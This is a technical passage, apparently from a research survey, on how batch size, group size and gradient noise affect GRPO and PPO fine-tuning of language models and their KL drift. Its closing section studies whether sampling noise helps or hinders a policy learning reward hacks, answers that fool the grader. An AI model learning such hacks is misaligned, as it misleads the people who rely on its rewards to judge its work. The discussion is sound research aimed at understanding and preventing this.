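The variance falls as $1/B$ only if the samples are independent, and rollouts for the same prompt have that prompt in common. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the two sources of noise. Let $\Sigma_{\mathrm{within}}$ be the covariance of single-rollout gradients for a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts, and let $\Sigma_{\mathrm{between}}$ be the covariance of the prompts' mean gradients. Averaging $G$ rollouts for one prompt leaves a covariance of $\Sigma_{\mathrm{within}}/G + \Sigma_{\mathrm{between}}$, and averaging over $P$ independent prompts divides both terms by $P$:

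$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{\Sigma_{\mathrm{within}}}{PG} + \frac{\Sigma_{\mathrm{between}}}{P}$$

Extra rollouts per prompt reduce only the first term, while extra prompts reduce both. If $B = PG$ is fixed, the first term stays the same and the second grows in proportion to $G$. One rollout per prompt then gives the least noise, provided the baseline does not come from the group.

How much this matters depends on the between-prompt share of the variance of a single rollout's gradient. If that share is 10%, 4 prompts with 8 rollouts each give a gradient estimate with 70% more variance than 32 prompts with one rollout each. If it is 1%, the variance is only 7% higher.

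Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied the same kind of split to GRPO-style training with verifiable rewards in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (ICML 2026). In their experiments, within-prompt noise dominated, and the batch size that mattered was approximately the total number of rollouts. Choi and colleagues found that the allocation of rollouts across prompts still makes a difference. They fixed the baselines in advance so that only the allocation varied, and followed a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 updates. At every update, an estimate of the gradient variance based on Adam's moments was higher with 8 rollouts per prompt than with one, and the gap was wider for prompts from several domains than for mathematics alone. The two results are compatible because a small between-prompt term can still matter once it is multiplied by $G$. Counting total rollouts is probably safest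 when the prompts are similar and the groups are of moderate size.

Longer answers increase the within-prompt part of the gradient noise. *VL Norm* (2025) sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and found that the squared distance of each answer's gradient from the mean gradient grew about linearly with the answer's length.

Reusing rollouts also adds gradient noise. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes four updates per round of sampling as typical. After the first update, the probability ratios weight some answers more than others, which has much the same effect as using fewer samples. Bansal and colleagues model this as additional within-prompt noise and found that reuse raised the critical batch size substantially. They see this as an advantage for a large cluster, which can spread each update over more GPUs without losing efficiency. But if a developer is limited to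 32 rollouts, the updates that reuse them fall even further below the critical batch size.

### Groups that give no gradient

With rewards of 0 or 1 and independent answers, a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$ produces a group of identical rewards, and so no policy gradient, with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a pass rate of 0.1, about 66% of groups of 4 give no gradient, compared with about 19% of groups of 16. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and estimated that 44% of groups of 8 give no gradient. Subsampling the recorded answers directly gave a result within two percentage points of that estimate.

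A dataset's average pass rate can hide how many groups are uniform. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is 0.5. If every prompt had that pass rate, only 12.5% of groups of 4 would be uniform, but the actual proportion is 66%. Such differences in difficulty can explain why Kulkarni and colleagues logged so many more uniform groups than independent answers would produce.

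With few prompts, the policy gradient can be zero for a whole update. With four prompts, each with a pass rate of 0.1 and 4 rollouts, this happens in about 19% of updates. Adam still changes the weights in those updates because it follows a running average of earlier gradients.

Larger groups are not always a better use of the same number of rollouts. At this pass rate, 64 rollouts give an average of 5.5 informative groups when split into groups of 4, and 3.3 when split into groups of 16. The larger groups cover fewer prompts, but an average of 52 rollouts fall in informative groups instead of 22. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, which keeps the number of informative groups constant but requires extra generation.

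### Errors in a small group's baseline

GRPO can't use the allocation with the least noise, one rollout per prompt, because it computes the baseline from a group of rollouts for the same prompt. If the baseline for each reward is the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, noise in that mean multiplies the variance of the advantage by $G/(G-1)$. The within-prompt noise therefore roughly doubles for groups of 2, rises by a third for groups of 4 and rises by 7% for groups of 16.

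Putting this factor into the split above gives a rough rule for dividing a fixed number of rollouts. If $w$ and $v$ are the traces of $\Sigma_{\mathrm{within}}$ and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{between}}$, the total variance is about

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{G}{G-1}\,w + G\,v\right)$$

which is smallest at $G = 1 + \sqrt{w/v}$. A between-prompt share of 10% gives a group size of 4, and a share of 1% gives 11. The batch size drops out, so by this rule a developer who has to shrink the batch should cut prompts and leave the groups alone. (The rule ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation and assumes that an answer's reward is unrelated to the length of its log-probability gradient.)

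Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion from a more general analysis. They show that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic, a well-understood type of estimator that averages over pairs of samples. With enough samples, it performs as well as an estimator that knows the true baseline. In their theory, the best group size depends on the data and the model but not on the training budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that the best size did depend on the budget for 7-billion-parameter models trained with groups of 4 to 32, with small groups preferable at low budgets and large ones at high budgets. But larger groups also used more computation per update, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of batch size.

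PPO's critic can also provide a baseline that lowers the noise scale, but Wei and colleagues warn that an imperfect critic can bias the gradient in a way that larger batches do not correct.

GRPO also counts each reward in its own baseline, which shrinks the advantage. Bay and Yearick show that if $b_i$ is the mean of the other rewards, then

$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

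In the earlier arithmetic example with two right answers out of eight, the other seven rewards average 1/7 for a right answer. Subtracting that average from the right answer's reward of 1 leaves 6/7, and 7/8 of 6/7 is 0.75, as before. Because the factor is the same for every rollout, a higher learning rate can make up for it. Cutting $G$ from 16 to 4 without retuning the learning rate shortens the average gradient by 20%, though Adam largely cancels such constant factors.

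The baseline looks worse when only informative groups, those that give a gradient, are considered. At a pass rate of 0.1, the mean reward in informative groups of 4 is about 0.29. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that this kind of error always gives too little weight to right answers on hard prompts and to wrong answers on easy prompts. They argue that the policy therefore learns too little from hard prompts, and a reweighting method based on this idea improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. However, they note that the error averages to zero once the uniform groups are included. Those groups contribute nothing to the gradient, so a prompt's expected gradient is still correct apart from the factor $(G-1)/G$. The improvement may come from emphasizing hard prompts rather than from removing a bias.

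### Dividing by a noisy standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does change what GRPO optimizes. For a group with $k$ right answers, Bay and Yearick prove that the update is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the right and the wrong answers. (They divide by $G$ inside the standard deviation. Using $G-1$ rescales all updates from groups of the same size equally.) In very large groups, the division multiplies a prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which favours very hard and very easy prompts.

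Small groups of rollouts give poor estimates of the standard deviation used to normalize advantages. At a pass rate of 0.1, the true standard deviation is 0.3, but the estimate from a group of 4 is either zero or at least 0.43. If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73, compared with 3 using the true mean and standard deviation.

Group size therefore affects how much each prompt contributes to the gradient, as well as how noisy the gradient is. Smaller groups reduce the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to prompts with extreme pass rates. Bay and Yearick calculate this effect in a simple model with one adjustable parameter per prompt. Compared with a prompt with a 50% pass rate, a prompt with a 5% pass rate has an average gradient 44% as large in very large groups, 25% as large in groups of 8, and 19% as large in groups of 2. With two rollouts,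 an informative group always has one right and one wrong answer, so its standard deviation is always the same and dividing by it doesn't change the relative weights. The average gradient comes within 5% of its large-group value with 11 rollouts for the easier prompt and 69 for the harder one.

The effect on accuracy may be modest. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports GRPO runs with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using four other normalizations, including one without the division. After 80 updates, their accuracies, averaged over two seeds, were between 0.497 and 0.537, while seeds of the same variant differed by up to 0.018.

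### Rewards that barely separate the answers

The advantages can also be small because the reward model gives similar scores to every answer the policy is likely to write. The gradient averages each answer's advantage times its log-probability gradient, so it is near zero when the advantages are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the *reward variance* as the variance of the rewards over the policy's answers to a prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) bounds the length of the gradient for a single prompt by a constant times the square root of this variance.

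Razin and colleagues also prove that low reward variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly later on. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold lower variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. They assume exact gradients, so a larger batch would not help. A more accurate reward model would not necessarily help either, since it could rank every pair of answers correctly and still give them nearly equal scores. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave a better policy than training on the true reward.

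Low reward variance does not by itself increase the noise scale. *MMR1* (2025) expresses the variance of a prompt's gradient as the reward variance times a term that depends only on the policy, which is accurate if rewards are unrelated to the lengths of the log-probability gradients. Making all the rewards ten times smaller shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

Randomness in the scoring makes the gradient noisier, for example when a language model judge gives the same answer different scores on different occasions. *RAGEN-2* models the reward as a part that depends on the answer plus independent noise. If the first part has a variance of 0.01 and the noise has a variance of 0.04, the expected gradient is the same as without the noise, but the variance of the gradient estimate is about five times as large, so the batch must be about five times as large for an equally accurate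 estimate. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not fix this, because it enlarges small gaps between scores whatever their cause. A group whose scores differ only because of the judge's randomness therefore gets advantages as large as those of a group with real differences in quality.

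## Theory of how gradient noise moves the policy away from its start

Gradient noise slows learning and also moves the weights. Each update takes the policy partly along the true gradient and partly in a random direction, and both movements add to the KL drift. Whether a small batch increases the drift depends on how the two movements accumulate over a run.

### The KL cost of one update

When the weights change by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about

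$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[z z^\top\big]$$

Here $z$ is the log-probability gradient of answer $y$, written as a column vector, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of answers change when the weights move in a given direction. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives this expansion, with an error that grows as the cube of the step. Because the leading term is quadratic, halving an update cuts its KL to a quarter, as *LoGRA* (2026) notes.

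Now suppose the trainer takes a plain gradient step, $\Delta\theta = -\epsilon \hat g$, where $\hat g$ averages $B$ independent rollouts and has mean $g$ and covariance $\Sigma/B$. Averaging over the batches it might have drawn gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\left(g^\top F g + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

The algebra matches McCandlish and colleagues' expansion of the loss, with $F$ replacing the Hessian. The loss also has a first-order term, which noise doesn't change on average, but KL has no such term, so noise in any direction that affects the policy adds to the drift.

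Policy-gradient noise is strongest in those same directions. A rollout's gradient is its advantage $A$ times its log-probability gradient. If the two factors' sizes are unrelated and the mean gradient is small, $\Sigma$ is about $\mathbb{E}[A^2]\,F$, so the noise is largest where the policy is most sensitive. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) gives an upper bound on the KL of one update that also contains the squared advantage, and uses that bound to justify shrinking very large advantages.

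### Adding up the updates

Suppose $g$, $\Sigma$ and $F$ stay the same for $T$ updates, each on fresh rollouts. The true gradient pushes the same way every time, so the distance it covers grows as $T$ and its KL as $T^2$. The noise is independent from one batch to the next and partly cancels, so its KL grows only as $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\left(T^2\, g^\top F g + T\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

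Dividing the noise part by the signal part leaves

$$\frac{\text{noise KL}}{\text{signal KL}} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad K = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{g^\top F g}, \qquad N = BT$$

where $N$ is the total number of rollouts. $K$ is a relative of the gradient noise scale, and replacing $F$ with the identity matrix gives the simple noise scale exactly. With $T = N/B$, the drift becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{B}\right)^2\big(N^2\, g^\top F g + N\,\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)\big)$$

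For a given number of rollouts, the batch size $B$ affects the expected drift only through $\epsilon/B$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size. Scaling the step size in proportion to $B$ therefore keeps both the expected drift and its split between signal and noise the same at every batch size.

This derivation is simplified and is not a published theorem, but closely related versions of its parts have been published. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) works out a toy case in which the mean displacement of the weights and the covariance of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of updates. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does the same for GRPO with Adam and shows that neither quantity, counted per rollout, depends on the batch size once the learning rate follows the matching rule. Both papers' derivations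 measure distance in weight space rather than KL.

### An example with K = 4,000

A run with $B = 1{,}024$ and $T = 100$ uses 102,400 rollouts. If $K$ is 4,000, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.04, and noise accounts for about 4% of the KL.

With $B = 16$ and the same step size and number of updates (100), the run uses 1,600 rollouts. The ratio rises to 2.5 and the noise share to about 71%. Both runs move equally far along the true gradient, so to first order they gain the same proxy reward, but the small-batch run has 3.4 times the KL drift.

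If the small-batch run instead takes steps 64 times smaller and makes 6,400 updates, it uses 102,400 rollouts and covers the same distance along the gradient. Its total drift then matches that of the large-batch run, and its noise share is again 4%.

In this model, wasteful drift comes from using too few rollouts in total, or from a step size so large that the policy covers the distance before enough rollouts have averaged out the noise. A small $B$ does not cause wasteful drift by itself.

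The value of 4,000 is only illustrative. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, Li, Quan and colleagues found a simple noise scale above 60,000 rollouts at every checkpoint after the first few steps. $K$ can differ from the simple noise scale because $F$ weights some directions more than others. If $K$ were 60,000, noise would cause about 38% of the drift over their usual budget of 98,304 rollouts, at any batch size.

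### Adam and the square-root rule

Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its root-mean-square size. Hilton and colleagues explain what this does when the batch is well below the noise scale. The root-mean-square size is then mostly noise and proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$, so a smaller batch gets a larger denominator. With learning rate $\eta$, the update is roughly

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\sqrt{B}\,P\hat g, \qquad P = \mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)^{-1/2}$$

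where $P$ rescales each weight's gradient by its own noise level. Repeating the derivation with this update gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\eta^2}{B}\,\big(N^2\, g^\top PFP g + N\,\mathrm{tr}(FP\Sigma P)\big)$$

The ratio is still $K/N$, with $K now defined by the rescaled gradients, but $B$ enters through $\eta^2/B$, so the learning rate should scale with the square root of the batch size. When the batch shrinks from 1,024 rollouts to 16, Adam already makes the signal part of each step 8 times smaller, and the trainer only has to cut the learning rate by the remaining factor of 8.

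The table shows the results when the trainer does not do so. KL is given as a multiple of the large-batch run's signal KL, and $K$ is 4,000 for both optimizers.

| Optimizer | $B$ | Step size or learning rate | Updates | Rollouts | Signal KL | Noise KL | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1,024 | Reference | 100 | 102,400 | 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Gradient descent | 16 | Unchanged | 100 | 1,600 | 1 | 2.5 | 71% |
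| Gradient descent | 16 | 1/64 | 6,400 | 102,400 | 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Adam | 16 | Unchanged | 100 | 1,600 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 71% |
| Adam | 16 | Unchanged | 800 | 12,800 | 1 | 0.31 | 24% |
| Adam | 16 | Unchanged | 6,400 | 102,400 | 64 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Adam | 16 | 1/8 | 6,400 | 102,400 | 1 | 0.04 | 4% |

With Adam, the effect of shrinking the batch at a fixed learning rate depends on when the runs are compared. After 100 updates, the small-batch run has about 5% of the large-batch run's drift, and most of that 5% is noise. Once it has moved as far along the gradient as the large-batch run, it has 26% more drift. After the same number of rollouts, it has 64 times as much, nearly all of it signal, although a real run would leave the range of the quadratic approximation long before then. Comparing the same pair of runs at equal updates and at equal rollouts could therefore lead to opposite conclusions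 about how batch size affects drift.

Malladi and colleagues give the full version of the square-root rule. If the batch size is multiplied by $\kappa$, the learning rate is multiplied by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ are multiplied by $\kappa$, and the small constant in Adam's denominator is divided by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the decay rates of Adam's two running averages. For a batch 64 times smaller, $\beta_1$ rises from 0.9 to 0.998. From the same starting value, the full rule can't be applied to a batch more than 10 times larger, because $\beta_1$ would have to be negative.

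They prove that runs related by this rule approximately follow the same stochastic differential equation if noise dominates the gradient and is not too heavy-tailed. According to *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), however, the rule leaves the equation unchanged but alters its initial condition, and the equation holds mainly near convergence. This objection matters here because RL fine-tuning may stop well short of convergence. The newer derivation in *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) is an attempt to find all the scaling rules that preserve both Adam's memory and its randomness. One of its two limiting cases agrees with the square-root rule. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the rule kept learning curves aligned over a limited range of batch sizes in GRPO runs with one update per round of sampling.

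The rule also assumes that the constant in Adam's denominator is negligible. Hilton and colleagues note that Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum if the gradients are so small that the constant dominates. In that case, the learning rate should change in proportion to $B$.

### When the gradient changes

In a real run, the gradient changes over time. Suppose its direction changes completely ten times over the 102,400 rollouts, so that movement in one stretch doesn't add to movement in another. The signal KL is then a tenth as large, while the noise KL is the same, so the noise share rises from 4% to 28%. The noise share depends on the number of rollouts in each stretch. If the gradient changes because the policy has moved, two runs with different batch sizes and matched learning rates go through the same stretches after the same numbers of rollouts, so the noise share still doesn't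 depend on batch size.

The gradient also shrinks as the policy succeeds more often. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* writes the policy gradient for one prompt with success rate $p$ as $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of right and wrong answers. The variance of the rewards is also $p(1-p)$. If nothing else changes, $K$ is therefore proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$ and rises about fivefold as the success rate goes from 50% to 95%, so noise makes up a larger share of the drift added late in a run.

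A step that is too large can do harm even without noise. The same paper constructs a case in which every update points in a good direction, but an oversized constant step makes the success rate fall at every update until it reaches zero. The noise share is therefore a poor guide to whether a run is safe. The most dangerous run in the table, the Adam run with 64 times the signal drift, has a noise share of only 4%.

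Li, Quan and colleagues tested whether steady drift or accumulated noise leads to collapse. If a run fails once its drift reaches some threshold, the number of rollouts before failure should vary as $\eta^{-1}$, so halving the learning rate $\eta$ should double it. If accumulated noise causes the failure, the number should vary as $\eta^{-2}$, because the noise behaves like a random walk, and halving the learning rate should quadruple it. They fitted 21 GRPO runs without a clip, covering a 32-fold range of batch sizes and a nearly sixfold range of learning rates, and found an exponent of about −0.7, which clearly favours drift over noise. Individual runs varied a great deal, though, and two seeds with the same settings failed after 86,000 and 26,000 rollouts. The threshold is also a hypothesis about collapsing accuracy, and a policy that is learning a hack may never collapse in that sense.

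### When a KL penalty pulls back

Near the starting policy, a KL penalty acts like a spring, pulling the policy back with a force proportional to how far it has moved. This pull eventually balances the push from gradient noise, and the part of the KL caused by noise settles at a constant level.

McCandlish and colleagues solve the same kind of balance for gradient descent on a quadratic loss, where the ratio $\epsilon/B$ acts as a temperature. If a penalty with coefficient $\beta$ supplies all the curvature, their equation gives

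$$\text{noise KL} \approx \frac{\epsilon\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{4\beta B}$$

The total number of rollouts no longer appears in the formula, so training for longer does not average the noise away. Cutting the batch from 1,024 to 16 at a fixed step size makes this part of the drift 64 times larger, or 8 times larger with Adam. Scaling the step size by the matching rule removes the increase in both cases, and $\beta$ needs no adjustment. With a weak penalty, the policy may not reach this balance before the run ends, and until it does the earlier formula is more accurate.

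### Rounding and Adam's averaging window

The derivation assumes exact weights, but 16-bit weights are rounded after every update unless the trainer keeps a higher-precision master copy. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, this rounding erases typical Adam updates to any weight larger than about 0.0005. For a batch 64 times smaller, the square-root rule divides the learning rate by 8, which lowers that threshold to about 0.00006. A small-batch run that follows the rule therefore loses more of its updates than one that keeps the original learning rate, and it loses signal as well as noise. Li, Quan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a master copy in all their runs.

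Adam's running averages cover a fixed number of updates, so they cover fewer rollouts when the batch is small. With the usual settings, the average of the gradient spans about 10 updates and the average of its square about 1,000. These are roughly 10,000 and a million rollouts at $B = 1{,}024$, but only 160 and 16,000 at $B = 16$. The shorter average of the gradient matters little for the drift in a long run, because each gradient still has its full effect on the weights, spread over the next few updates. Hilton and colleagues tried adjusting both decay rates in the one game where their small-batch results fell clearly short, but a large gap remained.

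A run is more fragile at the start because Adam's first update moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, and with a small batch the direction is mostly noise. For a similar reason, Malladi and colleagues' theorem for Adam applies only after an initial phase. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), constant learning rates made GRPO runs with a batch size of 64 collapse immediately, although earlier work had found such schedules stable with large batches. A warm-up followed by a gradual decay fixed the problem, but because the two were introduced together, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the warm-up.

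### Clipping depends on the batch size

When a trainer makes several updates per round of sampling, the batch size affects how often PPO's clip acts, even if the learning rate follows the square-root rule. Li, Quan and colleagues compared rounds of 512 and 4,096 rollouts, each split into 8 updates. The larger batch takes steps $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as large, so its probability ratios should spread 2.8 times as far within a round. The measured factor was close to 2.8 from the third update on.

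In replays of saved checkpoints at the highest of the main learning rates, the clip removed about 0.5% of tokens in the large batch and 0.05% in the small one. The removed tokens' gradient was typically 50–70% as long as the full gradient in the large batch, compared with 10–20% in the small batch. The clip delayed collapse about fourfold for the large batch and twofold for the small one. A developer who shrinks the batch and correctly lowers the learning rate therefore loses some of the clip's protection against collapse.

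Clipping the length of the gradient has the opposite bias. When noise dominates, a batch 64 times smaller gives gradients about 8 times as long, so a fixed cap shortens far more of the small batch's updates. Li, Quan and colleagues turned clipping off in their main runs because it interferes with the square-root rule.

### Why ordinary PPO is not batch-size invariant

Hilton and colleagues trace the problem with PPO's clip to the "old" policy in its probability ratio, which has two separate uses. First, it corrects for the fact that a different policy wrote the rollouts. Only the policy that wrote them, the *behaviour policy*, can do this. Second, it is the anchor from which the clip measures how far the current policy has moved. Any recent policy can be this anchor, which they call the *proximal policy*, and its age is what matters.

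Ordinary PPO uses the policy that collected the rollouts as the anchor for clipping, so how often the anchor updates depends on how many rollouts the trainer collects per round. Suppose a trainer goes from 8,192 rollouts per round to 128 and shrinks the minibatches to match. The anchor now updates 64 times over 8,192 rollouts instead of once. With a clip range of 0.2, the old setup allows a token's probability to grow by a factor of 1.2 over those rollouts, while the new one allows a factor of 1.2 to the power of 64, or about 117,000. The clip now barely limits how fast the policy can move, and changing the learning rate does not restore that limit.

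The repair is to give each use its own policy:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}}\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}$$

where all the probabilities are for token $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the clip range. If the two policies coincide, this is the usual PPO objective. For the proximal policy, Hilton and colleagues use a moving average of the weights, with a default average age of 8 updates. When the batch shrinks by a factor $c$, they multiply this age by $c$, which keeps it constant in rollouts. For $c = 64$ the average age becomes 512 updates, and the decay rate of the moving average goes from 0.889 to 0.998. They also divide Adam's learning rate by $\sqrt{c}$, estimate the statistics for normalizing advantages from $c$ times as many rounds, and go through each set of data only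 once.

They tested this on 16 video games with Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO, going from 256 parallel copies of each game down to one. The final normalized score differed by an average of 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches, or 0.019 excluding the game Heist. Without the learning-rate adjustment, training became highly unstable at the smallest batch sizes. Omitting the adjustment to the anchor's age made little difference, which they attribute to this algorithm's low sensitivity to the strength of its KL penalty. The experiments therefore support the learning-rate rule more strongly than the new anchor. The experiments also used small game-playing networks and compared scores rather than KL drift.

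Other settings that count updates need the same adjustment. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, which is every 204,800 rollouts if each step uses 512. At 8 rollouts per step, the same setting would replace it every 3,200 rollouts, and the KL penalty would do much less to limit how fast the policy moves.

A separate anchor is harder to use when memory is short, because it requires another copy of the weights, or of the adapter alone with LoRA. Hilton and colleagues calculated that it also adds 30% to PPO's computation, not counting the computation needed to run the games. A trainer who makes a single update per round doesn't need the anchor, because the clip never takes effect in that case.

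Hilton and colleagues advise people working with small batches to tune the learning rate first and to watch what fraction of ratios the clip affects. If that fraction is much less than 1%, they suggest collecting more data per round or using an older anchor. This threshold may not carry over from games to language models, because in Li, Quan and colleagues' large batch, the clip removed 0.5% of tokens and much of the gradient came from those tokens.

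## Whether sampling noise helps or hinders the learning of reward hacks

Two runs with the same KL drift can differ in whether they moved towards better answers or towards answers that fool the grader. Gradient noise might steer the policy away from fragile hacks, but it might also let a hack take hold through a few lucky rollouts that a larger sample would have outweighed.

### The implicit penalty on steep regions

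The case for noise starts with the fact that optimizers move in discrete steps. The continuous path of steepest descent, called *gradient flow*, bends as the gradient changes, but a step of size $\epsilon$ goes straight. Gradient flow would move the weights by about $-\epsilon g + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 Hg$, where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian, and the step leaves out the second term. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent therefore stays close to the gradient flow of a slightly different loss:

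$$L + \frac{\epsilon}{4}|g|^2$$

In effect, the trainer has unintentionally added a penalty on large gradients. The penalty favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the result to minibatches from a fixed dataset, with each example used once per epoch. If the dataset is much larger than the batch, the average path follows the modified loss

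$$L + \frac{\epsilon}{4}|g|^2 + \frac{\epsilon}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

The last term penalizes gradient noise and grows as the batch size $B$ shrinks. In experiments with an image classifier, explicitly adding this penalty to a run with a small learning rate recovered most of the test accuracy that a large learning rate gives.

Smith and colleagues also replaced each update with 16 smaller ones on the same batch. This leaves the random movement of the weights unchanged to first order but weakens the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, which suggests that the benefit came from the penalty rather than the random movement.

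### What remains once the learning rate is retuned

The noise penalty depends on $\epsilon/B$, the same ratio that governs KL drift under plain gradient descent. Suppose the simple noise scale is 4,000 rollouts. At $B = 1{,}024$, the two penalties add up to 4.9 times $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}|g|^2$. At $B = 16$ with the same step size, they add up to 251 times that amount, a 51-fold increase. But if the step size falls 64-fold along with the batch, the total is 3.9 in the original units, about 20% less than in the large-batch run. A developer who lowers the learning rate in proportion to the batch size therefore gets no extra protection from the small batch. The classifier experiments are consistent with this, since different batch sizes reached similar test accuracy when $\epsilon/B$ was constant, as long as the batch was not too large.

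RL fine-tuning also breaks an assumption behind the noise term. When each example appears once per epoch, whatever is in one batch can't be in the next, so the batches are slightly negatively correlated. Rollouts are fresh samples from the current policy. Repeating the calculation for $m$ updates on independent batches gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_m] \approx \theta_0 - m\epsilon\, g + \frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,\epsilon^2 Hg$$

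Gradient flow has $m^2$ in place of $m(m-1)$. The difference accounts for the penalty on $|g|^2$ and contains no noise term, so at this order the batch size has no effect on the average path. This is a derivation for plain gradient steps, not a published result about language models. Prompts are a partial exception because many trainers go through a fixed list of them once per epoch. The penalty could then act on the noise between prompts, but Bansal and colleagues found that noise within prompts dominates.

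*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) derives a version for a single update that penalises the squared gradient on that update's batch. This version still lacks the noise term because it compares the update with a path that follows the loss on the same batch.

Over longer stretches of training, noise can still favour flat regions, because random displacements raise the loss more where it curves sharply. This effect depends on the form of the noise. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) gives the example of a valley of equally good solutions. Minibatch training moves along the valley towards the solutions with the smallest weights, whether or not examples can repeat within an epoch, but gradient descent with artificial noise does not.

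Adam's running averages can push training towards sharper regions. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, calculate that with large batches, a longer average of the squared gradient strengthens this push. With small batches the relation reverses, and a longer average can counteract the push. This is a better argument for small batches than the one for plain gradient descent, because it covers the optimizer that developers use. But the reversal happens around the simple noise scale, which is far above 512 rollouts in the earlier estimates for language models. Batches of 32 and 512 would therefore both count as small. The analysis also assumes a fixed dataset, and its experiments used supervised language modelling.

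### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Flatness matters for reward hacking only if the proxy is more reliable in flat regions. Ackermann and colleagues give an argument in three steps:

- Penalizing the gradient leads to maxima of the expected proxy reward that are flat in weight space.
- At a flat maximum, two similar answers from the policy are unlikely to get very different proxy rewards.
- If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a large gap in the proxy reward must be a mistake.

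The third step gives a bound on the Bradley–Terry loss, the standard loss for a reward model's predictions of which of two answers people prefer. Suppose that the true rewards of two answers within a distance $\delta$ differ by at most $L\delta$, and let $q_K$ be the share of answer pairs that are this close but whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. If $K > L\delta$, the proxy's excess loss over the true reward is at least

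$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, q_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $L\delta = 0.5$, $K = 2$ and 10% of pairs in this category, the bound is about 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. Sharp errors are therefore guaranteed to cost something, though not necessarily much.

The second step is the weak one for language models because it assumes that the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with fixed covariance, as a robot controller might, and that the proxy reward varies smoothly with the action. Text is discrete, and there is no obvious distance between two answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward doesn't vary smoothly either. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also note that the argument doesn't rule out flat maxima where the proxy is wrong, and that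 gradient regularization could make hacking worse if a proxy has them.

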